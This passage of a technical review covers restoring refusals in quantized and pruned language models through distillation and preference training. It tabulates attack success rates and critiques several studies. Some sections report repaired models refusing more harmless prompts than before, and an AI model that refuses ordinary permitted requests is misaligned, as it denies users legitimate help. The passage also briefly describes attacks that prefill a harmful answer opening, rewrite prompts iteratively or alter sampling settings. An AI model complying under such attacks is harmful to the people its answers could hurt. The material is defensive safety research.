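The gradients matter more than these values. Under forward KL, the push on the refusing token's score is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and it vanishes once the student reaches 0.95. Under reverse KL, the push for the same probabilities is stronger, at 0.61. But if compression has damaged the student so badly that it refuses with probability 0.01, the forward push rises to 0.94, while the reverse push falls to 0.07 because reverse KL gives little weight to a token that the student almost never produces.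 Forward KL therefore looks like the safer choice for a build that has nearly stopped refusing.

Distillation of this kind is already commonly used to recover the general abilities of compressed models. *QATFactory* (2026) uses the original checkpoint as a frozen teacher for its quantized version and averages forward KL over tokens. When it trains an adapter, it adds it to the weights before rounding, so that training accounts for the rounding. *Quantization-Aware Healing* (2026) trains a 4-bit model with parts of its structure removed, using only the uncompressed model's probabilities. According to *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), distillation is especially useful when a model has gone through several stages of training that are hard to repeat. Safety training is often one of those stages, but all three methods are designed to recover accuracy,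 not refusals.

Some methods mix the two directions. *Right On Q* (2026), which aims to recover reasoning in quantized models, sets the mixture separately for each candidate token according to the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Fu and colleagues compared the directions on safety, using a full-precision Qwen3-0.6B:

| Loss | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
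|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Reverse KL | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Equal mixture | 15.4 | 6.4 |

The researchers prefer the mixture because the model trained on it refuses fewer harmless prompts. It is odd that averaging two losses gives results outside the range between those from each loss alone. They used a single random seed, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of these differences.

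### Letting the student write

Off-policy distillation trains the student on the teacher's texts. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student then generates new answers.

Off-policy and on-policy training differ when the student makes a mistake. A student damaged by compression might begin "Sure, here is", an opening that never occurs in the uncompressed model's refusals, so off-policy training gives it no example of how to switch to a refusal from there. On-policy training can, provided that the teacher would refuse after the same opening. But an aligned model often continues a harmful answer that has already begun, so an uncompressed teacher's predictions may match the student's at that point, leaving the loss close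 to zero. With a teacher like that, most of the correction has to come from the first few tokens.

Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the teacher an instruction along with each prompt. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model they are training. For harmful prompts the instruction is to refuse briefly, and for harmless ones it is to answer directly. The student receives only the prompt and learns to behave as if it had the instruction too.

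This works only if the instruction changes the teacher's answers. Fu and colleagues measured this with a flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which an instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. For Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction had a flip rate of 11%, and a strict one 77.5%. After training with 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones, the student gave harmful answers to 73.0% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set, when the teacher had been given the mild instruction, and to 5.1% when it had been given the strict one. Fu and colleagues report no corresponding increase in over-refusal, but in their results for this model, refusals of harmless prompts in one test set rose from 0.3% to 23.5%.

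In the main experiment, they used 40,000 prompts and updated all the weights. They compared on-policy distillation with supervised training on each model's own filtered refusals. Each cell gives the rate before training, after supervised training and after on-policy distillation:

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 |
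| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 |

On-policy distillation led to fewer harmful answers than the other method in four of the five models. It also led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts in four models, though not the same four. Both methods made every model refuse more harmless prompts than before.

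On-policy distillation had its clearest advantage over supervised training when an attacker wrote the opening of a harmful answer for the model. This attack succeeded in 0% to 3.6% of attempts after on-policy distillation and in 0.2% to 14.3% after supervised training, as would be expected if the students had learned to recover after a harmful opening. On-policy distillation did worse than supervised training in three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the model's replies.

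Fu and colleagues also measured where the untrained student diverged from the teacher. The divergence peaked in the first ten tokens of the reply and faded after about thirty. This suggests that the student may need to generate only short openings during a repair, which would save most of the computation.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared on-policy with off-policy distillation, using a full-precision student and a teacher that had learned safety during pre-training. Both students were very safe at first, with average attack success rates (ASRs) of 0.16% and 0.31%. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the on-policy student's ASR rose to 5.16% and the off-policy student's to 15.47%. The advantage of on-policy distillation may therefore matter mainly to people who plan to train a repaired model again.

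Neither comparison isolates the effect of training the student on its own outputs. Shang and colleagues used reverse KL on-policy and forward KL off-policy. Fu and colleagues used single tokens as targets in supervised training and whole distributions in on-policy training.

### What distillation has restored in compressed models

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ShortOPD*, separated these factors on a pruned model. They removed nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, about a quarter of its parameters, and used the unpruned model as the teacher. They compared on-policy distillation with three alternatives: supervised training on reference answers, supervised training on the teacher's texts, and distillation of the teacher's probabilities on fixed texts. On-policy distillation restored about two-thirds of the unpruned model's average score in mathematics, code and open-ended writing.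 The pruned model scored 1.6 to 4.4 times as high with on-policy distillation as with the alternatives. They did not test refusal.

A milder version of the same pruning shows why such recovery is possible. With only four layers removed, the model solved 49.0% of the problems in a school mathematics test on one attempt, but 91.2% when given 64 attempts. The unpruned model solved 88.1% on one attempt. Pruning had made correct answers less likely but had not eliminated them. The same may be true of refusals, in which case training would only have to make them more likely again.

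On-policy training is less practical for badly damaged models because their outputs often get stuck in repetition. In a test of the model with nine layers removed, 84% of outputs ended this way. The teacher, which was the unpruned model, provided little correction on repeated text because it also assigns high probability to continuing a loop once it has started. The average divergence was 0.0014 on repeated tokens and 0.051 on ordinary ones. The researchers therefore kept the student's answers short until the repetition subsided, which cut training from 35.9 hours to 8.5, still a long time for a repair.

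Mathematics and code abilities also recovered much less when the researchers left out the corresponding prompts. By analogy, distillation on ordinary prompts alone would probably do little to restore refusals.

Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, tried a much shorter recovery. They compressed four models in 72 combinations of quantization, magnitude pruning and recovery training. For the recovery, they trained a rank-8 adapter for 200 steps on 256 short samples of web text. At 50% sparsity, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was useless, with a perplexity of 920.6. About two minutes of training brought this down to 24.3, compared with 11.8 before compression.

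They also checked whether the teacher had contributed. One version of the training included the uncompressed model's probabilities in the loss, and the other only predicted the next word of the web text. These are the perplexities on a larger test set:

| Model | Sparsity | Uncompressed | Pruned | With teacher | Without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 50% | 22.3 | 59.7 | 34.7 | 36.1 |
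| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 26.9 | 146.2 | 46.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 14.5 | 1,090.0 | 28.8 | 27.5 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B | 30% | 20.3 | 58.0 | 23.2 | 25.0 |

The teacher helped slightly in two models and hurt slightly in the other two, and Nema and colleagues conclude that recovery doesn't need one. But they measured perplexity and four accuracy benchmarks, not refusal. A model can already learn which word tends to come next from web text, so a teacher adds little there. Web text contains very few examples of an assistant declining a request, however, so 200 steps on it give a build almost no practice at refusing. Perplexity is also measured only on text the model didn't write, which may be why this study found so little benefit from a teacher when the pruned Qwen3-4B's own writing improved so much.

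Recovery training also failed whenever NF4 quantization came before pruning. In that order, the model collapsed with or without the adapter.

### Two teachers and the prompt template

Fine-tuning a model for a new skill, such as writing database queries, can weaken its refusals. Distilling everything from the original aligned model, which lacks that skill, would then remove it. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two teachers instead. The student learns from the original aligned model on harmful prompts and from a frozen copy of the current model on task prompts. The method repairs fine-tuned models, and the paper does not test it on compressed ones.

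For each token, the loss is forward KL over the teacher's most likely candidates (50 in one experiment), with all other tokens grouped as one more option. This avoids comparing tens of thousands of probabilities at every position. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm is off-policy by the usual definition, because it trains on stored examples and has no step in which the student generates text.

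The researchers first fine-tuned three models on task data mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, which raised their ASRs to about 60%. They then varied the prompt template, using a minimal template, the model's native chat template and one designed by an attacker. A prompt template is the fixed text and special markers that surround a request and mark where the model's reply should begin. When the repair used the native template, ASR in that template fell whichever template the harmful fine-tuning had used, to 2.1–2.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6.6–11.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.1–5.6% for Gemma-2-9B.

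The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with both the harmful fine-tuning and the repair in the native template, show what happens when a user switches templates afterwards. The rival method in the last row is supervised training on refusals with different weights for different tokens:

| Version | ASR, minimal template | ASR, native template | ASR, attacker's template | Correct database queries, native template |
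|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Two teachers | 19.7% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 62.6% |
| Weighted refusals | 36.4% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 35.8% |

The original model's attack success rate (ASR) in the minimal template was almost the same as the repaired model's 19.7%, which Guo and colleagues treat as a remaining weakness of the repair. The student seems to have copied its teacher closely, including this weakness, and the repair succeeded by the standard of restoring the original model's refusals.

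Repairs failed when they used the wrong template. When models were harmfully fine-tuned in the native template and then repaired in the minimal one, the attack success rate in the native template was still between 26.0% and 41.6%, even with 6,500 repair examples. A repair should therefore use the template that people will use with the model.

An ordinary compressed model probably needs only one teacher, the uncompressed model, which usually has all the same skills and performs them better. Training the compressed model on its own task outputs would preserve any damage from compression. Two teachers, one for refusals and one for tasks, make sense when the compressed model comes from a fine-tuned model whose refusals were already weak.

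Templates also matter when the training data contain nothing harmful. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models into smaller, full-precision ones on about 11,400 harmless instructions. The loss gave equal weight to reference answers and the teacher's probabilities. Testing always used the chat template:

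| Student and test | Before | Plain template | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The figures are attack success rates (ASRs). Training on harmless data alone had made the students much more willing to answer harmful requests, especially when it used the chat template. Reverse KL reduced this effect, but Gemma's ASR with the chat template was still 41.3%. Supervised training without a teacher raised Gemma's ASR to 53.2%, so distillation is not the only cause.

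The large rise in Gemma's ASR came when both the student and the teacher used the chat template. ASR was 18.3% when only the student used it and 16.9% when only the teacher did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template drives the loss of safety, but these results point more towards the combination. The students may also have partly copied weakened teachers. One of the paper's tables lists the teachers as fine-tuned, and in a separate experiment, fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on the chat-formatted data raised its ASR from 12.1% to 46.4%.

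The researchers suggest training in a plain template and deploying in the chat template. That may suit distillation on harmless tasks, but it conflicts with Guo and colleagues' finding that refusals should be taught in the native chat template. Both results make sense if training changes behaviour most in the template it uses. In that case, a repair that contains harmful prompts should use the chat template for both its refusals and its harmless examples, so that the compressed model learns to tell harmful and harmless prompts apart in the template used in deployment.

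### Faulty and missing teachers

A student that matches its teacher perfectly also inherits the teacher's mistakes. *ReCal* (2026), which recovers pruned models through on-policy distillation, warns that its students keep failure modes of both pruning and their teachers, and that better scores do not establish safety. Needless refusals can also pass from teacher to student during healing. Filtering can remove a harmful text from a supervised training set, but in distillation the teacher's probabilities can favour a harmful continuation even when the text is harmless. Instructing the teacher, as Fu and colleagues do, can correct those probabilities.

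People who download a compressed model may not have the uncompressed model, which serves as the teacher, or may not have enough memory to run it. A lack of memory is easier to work around in off-policy repair, because someone with a larger machine can save the teacher's texts and its most likely next tokens in advance. On-policy distillation needs the teacher throughout training, because the teacher has to score new text as the student writes it.

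A developer who substitutes another well-aligned model may get only its text, not its probabilities, if the model is available only through a company's online service. This was the case with o1-mini, and the substitution worked badly for Gemma-2-2B, which had an ASR of 21.6% after training.

An open model from a different family gives probabilities, but it usually divides text into different tokens than the student does, so the two distributions can't be compared token by token. Shang and colleagues instead group tokens that cover the same stretch of text and compare the groups. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, average ASR after later fine-tuning was 11.6%, against 18.7% for ordinary safety training. Pairing tokens by position gave 23.6%, which is worse than using no teacher.

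The compressed model could also be trained on the outputs of a frozen copy of itself that has been instructed to refuse. The same loss could train a learned prefix instead of the weights. Fu and colleagues tested this kind of self-teaching only at full precision, and they note that the model must still be able to do what the instruction asks. A developer can check this before training by measuring the flip rate, which is how often the instruction turns the compressed model's harmful answers into refusals. If it rarely does, the repair needs another source of refusals.

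## Preference training that favours the uncompressed model's answers

Supervised training on refusals gives a compressed model answers to imitate, while preference training also gives it answers to avoid, which are easiest to collect from the compressed model itself. Chen and colleagues used this approach in Q-resafe and tested it on quantized models, which makes it the most direct evidence on repair so far. For Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits, they report an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8% after repair, close to the uncompressed model's 0.3%. Four ordinary quantization methods left the ASR between 16.9% and 42.3%. The repair looks effective, but it is much less clear that quantization caused the loss of safety.

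### How the loss works

For each pair of answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen reference model:

margin = ln(*π*(preferred) / *π*₀(preferred)) − ln(*π*(rejected) / *π*₀(rejected))

loss = −ln *σ*(*β* × margin)

Here *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the reference, *β* is a setting, and *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model starts identical to the reference, so the margin is zero, *σ*(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

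Suppose training makes the preferred answer e⁶ (about 400) times as likely and the rejected answer e⁴ (about 55) times less likely. The margin is then 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). With *β* = 0.1, the loss is −ln *σ*(1) = 0.313. With *β* = 0.01, the value Chen and colleagues give, it is −ln *σ*(0.1) = 0.644. At the lower setting, a large change in the model barely reduces the loss, and reaching 0.313 would take a margin of 100 nats.

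DPO can train a model past the uncompressed model's refusal rate, because its loss keeps falling as the margin between refusing and complying grows and does not include the uncompressed model's probabilities. Suppose a compressed build refuses with probability 0.60 at the first token, where the uncompressed model refuses with probability 0.95. Closing that gap increases the margin by ln(0.95 / 0.60) + ln(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.54 nats. At *β* = 0.01, this lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.681, so training still increases the margin almost as strongly as it did at the start. Distillation would stop at 0.95. Q-resafe uses the quantized model as its reference, so any restraint from the loss keeps the patched model near the damaged build rather than the original. A long run could therefore produce a model that refuses more often than the original did.

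The loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. A margin of 10 nats can come from making the preferred answer e⁵ times less likely and the rejected one e¹⁵ times less likely. Making both answers less likely may be why DPO sometimes damages a model's writing. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained small patches for uncompressed models and found that DPO alone improved safety but degraded the text, while supervised training alone kept the text fluent but gave limited safety gains. Supervised training followed by DPO, with *β* at 0.1, improved safety and kept the text fluent. Q-resafe has no supervised stage.

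### Where the pairs come from

Q-resafe needs no human labels, because the uncompressed model's answer always counts as the preferred one and the quantized model's as the rejected one.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*, had already used this rule to restore conversation quality. They traced much of the loss to single tokens that rounding had changed. When they asked the Korean and English model Mi:dm-7B to explain the circle of fifths, the uncompressed version described it as a "musical" diagram, with a probability of 46.1% for that word and 14.9% for "visual". In a 4-bit AWQ build the probabilities were 17.4% and 32.4%, and the explanation went wrong from that word on. Preference training on a 4-bit build made "musical" more likely than "visual" again, at 29.5% to 23.0%. A refusal that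 depends on its first token could fail in the same way, so the approach suits safety patching.

The training used 50,000 English prompts. GPT-4 compared 4-bit versions of Mi:dm-7B with the uncompressed model on MT-Bench. The version that was only rounded lost 69% of the comparisons, a distilled version lost 53% and the preference-trained version lost 40%. Rounding had caused no safety loss to repair, though, as the rounded version scored 4.50 for harmlessness and the uncompressed model 4.45. The preference-trained version scored 4.58.

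Lee and colleagues prove that the uncompressed model's answer should be preferred to the compressed model's, but their proof treats the uncompressed model as the ideal. It therefore shows only that the answer is more typical of the uncompressed model, not that it is safer. The proof also assumes that each model gives its single most likely answer, whereas Q-resafe samples answers at random.

Favouring the uncompressed model's answer can backfire when both answers are good, because training still pushes the compressed model away from one of them. Lee and colleagues saw this when preference training did worst on questions that the quantized model had already answered well. In a safety repair, if both models refuse a prompt in different words, training makes a good refusal less likely.

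The other problem arises when the build refuses and the original doesn't. For Li and colleagues' NF4 build of Llama-3.2-1B, the prompts that changed outcome would give five pairs that teach the build to refuse and 16 that teach it to comply. Training on them would restore the original's behaviour faithfully, but few people would want that from a safety patch. Arif and colleagues avoid this by scoring both answers for risk and dropping any pair in which the scores are close or the preferred answer is too risky. Q-resafe would probably benefit from the same filter, especially with a model like Gemma-7B-Instruct, which gave some harmful answers before quantization.

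### Choosing which weights to change

Plain DPO may change every weight. Q-resafe tries to change only those that matter for safety, so that the build keeps its other abilities. It ranks weights with a score called SNIP, originally a pruning method:

score = |*w* × ∂*L* / ∂*w*|

where *L* is the negative log-probability of an answer given its prompt. The product of a weight and its gradient estimates how much *L* would change if that weight became zero. A weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.10, while a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.1 scores only 0.05, although it is ten times as large.

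The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Both models answer each prompt, which gives the preference pairs.
2. The software averages the SNIP scores over the calibration set and marks the top 60% of weights.
3. It translates those marks into masks for the two matrices of a low-rank adapter.
4. DPO updates the unmasked entries of the adapter.
5. The software rounds the adapter's product to the build's own number format and adds it to the quantized weights.
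6. Every 1,000 updates it computes the scores and masks again, because the ranking shifts as the weights change. A repair with fewer than 1,000 updates would compute them only once.

Some of the 40% of weights that should stay fixed will still change. Each number in an adapter matrix affects a whole row or column of the product, so masking the adapter can't confine the change to the selected weights. The formal objective also masks the product, but the published algorithm omits that step.

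SNIP is also not specific to safety, because it finds the weights that matter for whatever text it is run on. Part of the text Chen and colleagues used was a cleaned version of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that they describe as mixing harmful and harmless exchanges. Many weights that score highly on such text will be important for answering questions of any kind.

### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

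The main experiment used one epoch, a single pass through the training data, on harmless conversations from UltraChat. Chen and colleagues compared Q-resafe with AWQ and three methods that involve fine-tuning. AQLM fine-tunes after quantizing, LLM-QAT trains all the weights with rounding in the loop, and QLoRA trains an adapter on a quantized model. These are the ASRs by number of bits:

| Bits | Q-resafe | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
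|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

At 2 bits, the repaired model still gave harmful answers to about one request in eight, so preference training didn't compensate for very coarse rounding. Gemma-7B-Instruct came closer to its original ASR, with 10.1% at 4 bits compared with 9.2% before quantization.

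Harmless conversations surprisingly restored refusals, even though they contain few requests that either model would decline. Fine-tuning may have moved the model in a consistent direction that weakened refusal along with much else. Training the model to prefer the original's answers to ordinary questions would then push it back along that direction. If so, harmless prompts might help much less with a model whose weights have only been rounded, because rounding errors have no common direction to reverse.

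Chen and colleagues also varied the share of weights that Q-resafe updates, again at 4 bits:

| Share updated | ASR | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

They take the jump to 42.2% as proof that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial. But at 0% no weights are updated, so that row only gives the ASR of the unrepaired model. The other rows show that updating more weights works better, which would probably also hold for weights chosen at random. The experiment doesn't include the right comparison, which would be updating a random 60% of the weights. The extra 0.2 percentage points at 60% amount to about one answer if the test used all 520 AdvBench instructions.

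The time savings are also hard to explain, because multiplying an update by a mask of zeros saves little work. The computer must still run both answers through the whole network and calculate gradients.

A further experiment compared three ways of training on the same kind of repair data. It used two epochs on Alpaca, with two different 4-bit builds:

| Training | ASR, LLM-QAT build | ASR, QLoRA build | GPU hours, LLM-QAT build | GPU hours, QLoRA build |
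|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 12.4% | 26.9% | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 1.5% | 2.4% | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Plain DPO did as well as Q-resafe on both builds. The safety gain therefore seems to come from the preference pairs, and choosing which weights to update at most makes the repair faster.

The rejected answers are a plausible reason for DPO's large lead over supervised training. Supervised training uses only the refusals, while DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected answers the compressed model wrote, including openings such as "Sure, here is".

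### Damage from fine-tuning

Three of the four rival methods in these tests quantize the model and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal without any quantization, so a fair test needs an uncompressed model with the same fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report one for their harmful datasets. They fine-tuned on 10 or 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers, for five epochs, and measured these ASRs, with all quantized versions at 4 bits:

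| Version | Llama, 10 examples | Llama, 100 examples | Gemma, 10 examples | Gemma, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 50.0% | 80.3% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| AQLM | 77.4% | 81.9% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| LLM-QAT | 71.2% | 93.8% | 52.9% | 75.9% |
| QLoRA | 85.3% | 95.7% | 61.3% | 70.9% |
| Q-resafe | 13.5% | 14.1% | 10.4% | 11.0% |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the uncompressed Llama's attack success rate (ASR) by 80 points, and the quantized versions were only 1.6 to 15.4 points higher than the uncompressed model after fine-tuning. The AQLM-quantized Gemma was safer than the uncompressed Gemma after the same training. Quantization seems to matter more when there are few harmful examples. With ten, the ASR of Llama's quantized versions was 21 to 35 points higher than the uncompressed model's.

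That pattern agrees with *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, which finds that quantized models lose their safety during fine-tuning substantially more easily than full-precision ones. The paper attributes this to an initial shift from rounding, followed by a distorted training path. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain all the damage either, and some of it may come from combining fine-tuning with quantization.

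Chen and colleagues give no uncompressed control for the harmless UltraChat data, which produced the headline result. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest substitute in *Q-realign*, where they fine-tuned an uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca. Its rate of harmful answers on an AdvBench subset was 3.1% with clean data and 40.4% when 5% of the data was harmful. Clean fine-tuning alone looks too weak to explain the 42.3% that Chen and colleagues measured for QLoRA, although the data and training differed.

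The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request, could explain part of the gap. In most of these tests, it told the model to always carry out users' instructions. For one dataset, whose training examples taught the model to adopt an obedient identity, the test prompt demanded absolute obedience. Such prompts already make the model more likely to comply, so a small loss of refusal can produce many more harmful answers than it would under a neutral prompt. The results therefore probably overstate what an ordinary user would see.

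The harmful datasets also gave Q-resafe an advantage. The competing methods were trained on the harmful answers, while Q-resafe's published procedure uses only the prompts and has the original safe model write new answers. An ASR of 14.1% against 95.7% therefore compares training on refusals with training on harmful text. The result shows that a repair can work when a clean original is available, but not that Q-resafe resists harmful training data. The harmful examples and the test both came from AdvBench, and Chen and colleagues don't mention removing the training prompts before testing.

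### The AWQ comparison

AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it ought to show what quantization does by itself. Here the difficulty lies in how Chen and colleagues sampled the answers. They used a decoding attack, which changes the sampling settings until the model is more likely to comply. The uncompressed model also fails under this attack. These are ASRs for Llama-2-7B-Chat at six settings, where top-*k* and top-*p* are limits on which tokens the model may pick:

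| Setting | Uncompressed | AWQ, 4-bit | Q-resafe, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 30.6% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 25.7% |
| Top-*k* 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 26.4% |
| Top-*k* 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| Top-*p* 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 23.8% |
| Top-*p* 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 25.0% |

AWQ raised the ASR by 4.5 to 17.3 points, which is a real loss but far smaller than it appears in another comparison in the same paper. That comparison lists AWQ's worst result under the attack, 42.4%, beside results measured without the attack, and uses the uncompressed model's ordinary 0.3% as the baseline. The uncompressed model's ASR under the same attack is 25.1%. In the comparison of bit-widths, AWQ's 4-bit ASR is 17.4%. Different sampling settings could explain the difference, but Chen and colleagues don't discuss it.

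The attack barely changed the ASR of the uncompressed Gemma-7B-Instruct, which was 9.3% to 10.4% at the same six settings and 9.2% without the attack. The 4-bit AWQ build's ASR was still 5.7 to 7.5 points higher, which is better evidence that rounding alone removed some refusals.

The Q-resafe column also doesn't come from preference training. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues skipped DPO, searched the uncompressed model for safety-critical weights and kept those at 16 bits while quantizing the rest. Their project page describes the procedures with and without fine-tuning separately, but both have the same name. Keeping weights at 16 bits protects a model during compression but can't repair a compressed model that someone has already downloaded.

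It also uses more memory. If the default share of 60% applied here, the average weight would take 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits, nearly three times as many as in a true 4-bit model. With so much of the original left in place, it is unsurprising that its behaviour survived.

A test of three formats from bitsandbytes, a popular quantization library, could have provided the missing evidence, since none of them needs fine-tuning. After the repair, the ASR fell from 19.2% to 5.2% with the 8-bit format LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% with NF4, and from 35.2% to 6.0% with FP4, another 4-bit format. The repair appears to work on all three, although it leaves more harmful answers than in the main experiment. But the description of this test omits the sampling settings, the system prompt, and whether any fine-tuning came first. An ASR of 19.2% is surprisingly high for 8-bit rounding in a model that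 started at 0.3%, so something besides rounding may be involved.

### Gaps in the recipe

Anyone repeating the repair has to guess at several details. The main text gives the adapter's rank as 2,048, but the appendix gives it as 128. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 2,048 means training as many numbers as the matrix contains, while a rank of 128 means training 1,048,576, or 6.25% as many.

The source of the training answers is uncertain too. According to the method, the uncompressed model writes the preferred answers, but according to the appendix, two GPT-based services generated training pairs by playing a user and an assistant. If GPT models wrote some of the preferred answers, part of the improvement came from a stronger teacher rather than from restoring the original model's behaviour.

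The quality scores fit that suspicion. After repair on UltraChat, the 4-bit Llama model scored 7.14 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the uncompressed model, and Gemma rose from 6.25 to 6.75. It is not obvious how a model trained to prefer the original's answers over its own could outscore the original by half a point. On AlpacaEval, though, the repaired Llama scored slightly below the original, at 69.7 against 71.4, and variation in GPT-4's grading may explain some of the MT-Bench gain.

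The number of training examples is unclear. Chen and colleagues say the one-epoch run used a 200,000-conversation version of UltraChat, but elsewhere they describe the harmless dataset as ten random samples from UltraChat. Processing 200,000 conversations in 1.2 GPU hours would require a rate of 46 a second per GPU, which is implausibly fast for DPO on a model of this size.

The largest gap is that none of the experiments measures over-refusal, meaning how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. With a low *β* and no target probability to stop at, DPO could easily make the models refuse too much.

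### Alternatives during quantization

Published replies to Q-resafe have mostly proposed addressing safety earlier, while the quantization settings are being chosen. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* objects that Q-resafe handles only weights and mixes precisions, which loses some of the efficiency quantization is meant to provide. The mixed-precision objection applies more to the AWQ variant than to the DPO variant, which rounds its changes to the quantized model's own format.

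The proposed alternative resembles preference training in that it pulls the quantized model towards the safety-trained original and pushes it away from the base model, which has had no safety training. The push applies only to the 500 tokens on which those two models differ most. With the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B quantized to 4 bits, the method scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 for the best rival method and 62.6 for the model before quantization. SafetyBench measures accuracy on safety questions, so these scores don't show how often the model refuses. The method uses 128 ordinary text samples and takes about 26 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model, but whoever quantizes the model has to run it.

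Tan and colleagues work with models already damaged by fine-tuning. For each layer of the original aligned model, they train a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they choose settings that preserve the activations for harmless prompts and push those for harmful prompts further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. With 5% harmful data in the fine-tuning set, harmful answers fell from 40.4% to 7.9% in an 8-bit build. The method required harmful prompts but no written refusals, and took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They don't report over-refusal either, and pushing the activations for every prompt that looks harmful in the same direction could plausibly increase it.

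### What survives

Q-resafe's strongest evidence is its comparison of training methods on the same build. The obedient system prompt and the earlier fine-tuning were the same for all three methods, but preference training cut the ASR to between 1.5% and 2.4%, while supervised training left it at 12.4% and 26.9%. This is a good reason to try DPO on a quantized model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning. Plain DPO should be enough, since selecting weights by SNIP score brought no measurable gain in safety.

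The case is weaker for models that have only been rounded, including most of the builds people download. Only the bitsandbytes results may apply to them directly. A useful next experiment would start with AWQ and GPTQ builds that have lost refusals without fine-tuning, such as those Kadadekar found, and first rule out a faulty prompt format. It would then run supervised training and DPO on the same pairs, under a neutral system prompt, and count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests before and after.

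## Where the repair is stored: adapters, merged weights, prefixes and restored weights

Training can restore a compressed model's refusals, but saving the result can remove them again. Developers can store the repair in a separate adapter, in the compressed weights, in vectors that the software places before the prompt, or in weights restored at positions that pruning emptied. These options differ in how much they slow the model down and in how they fail.

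### Keeping the adapter separate

A separate 16-bit adapter is the safest place to store a small change. The compressed weights stay as they are, and the adapter isn't rounded to their coarse quantization levels, so an update of 0.003 stays very close to 0.003. If the repair causes trouble, removing the adapter undoes it. But anyone who copies the compressed model without the adapter gets the unrepaired version.

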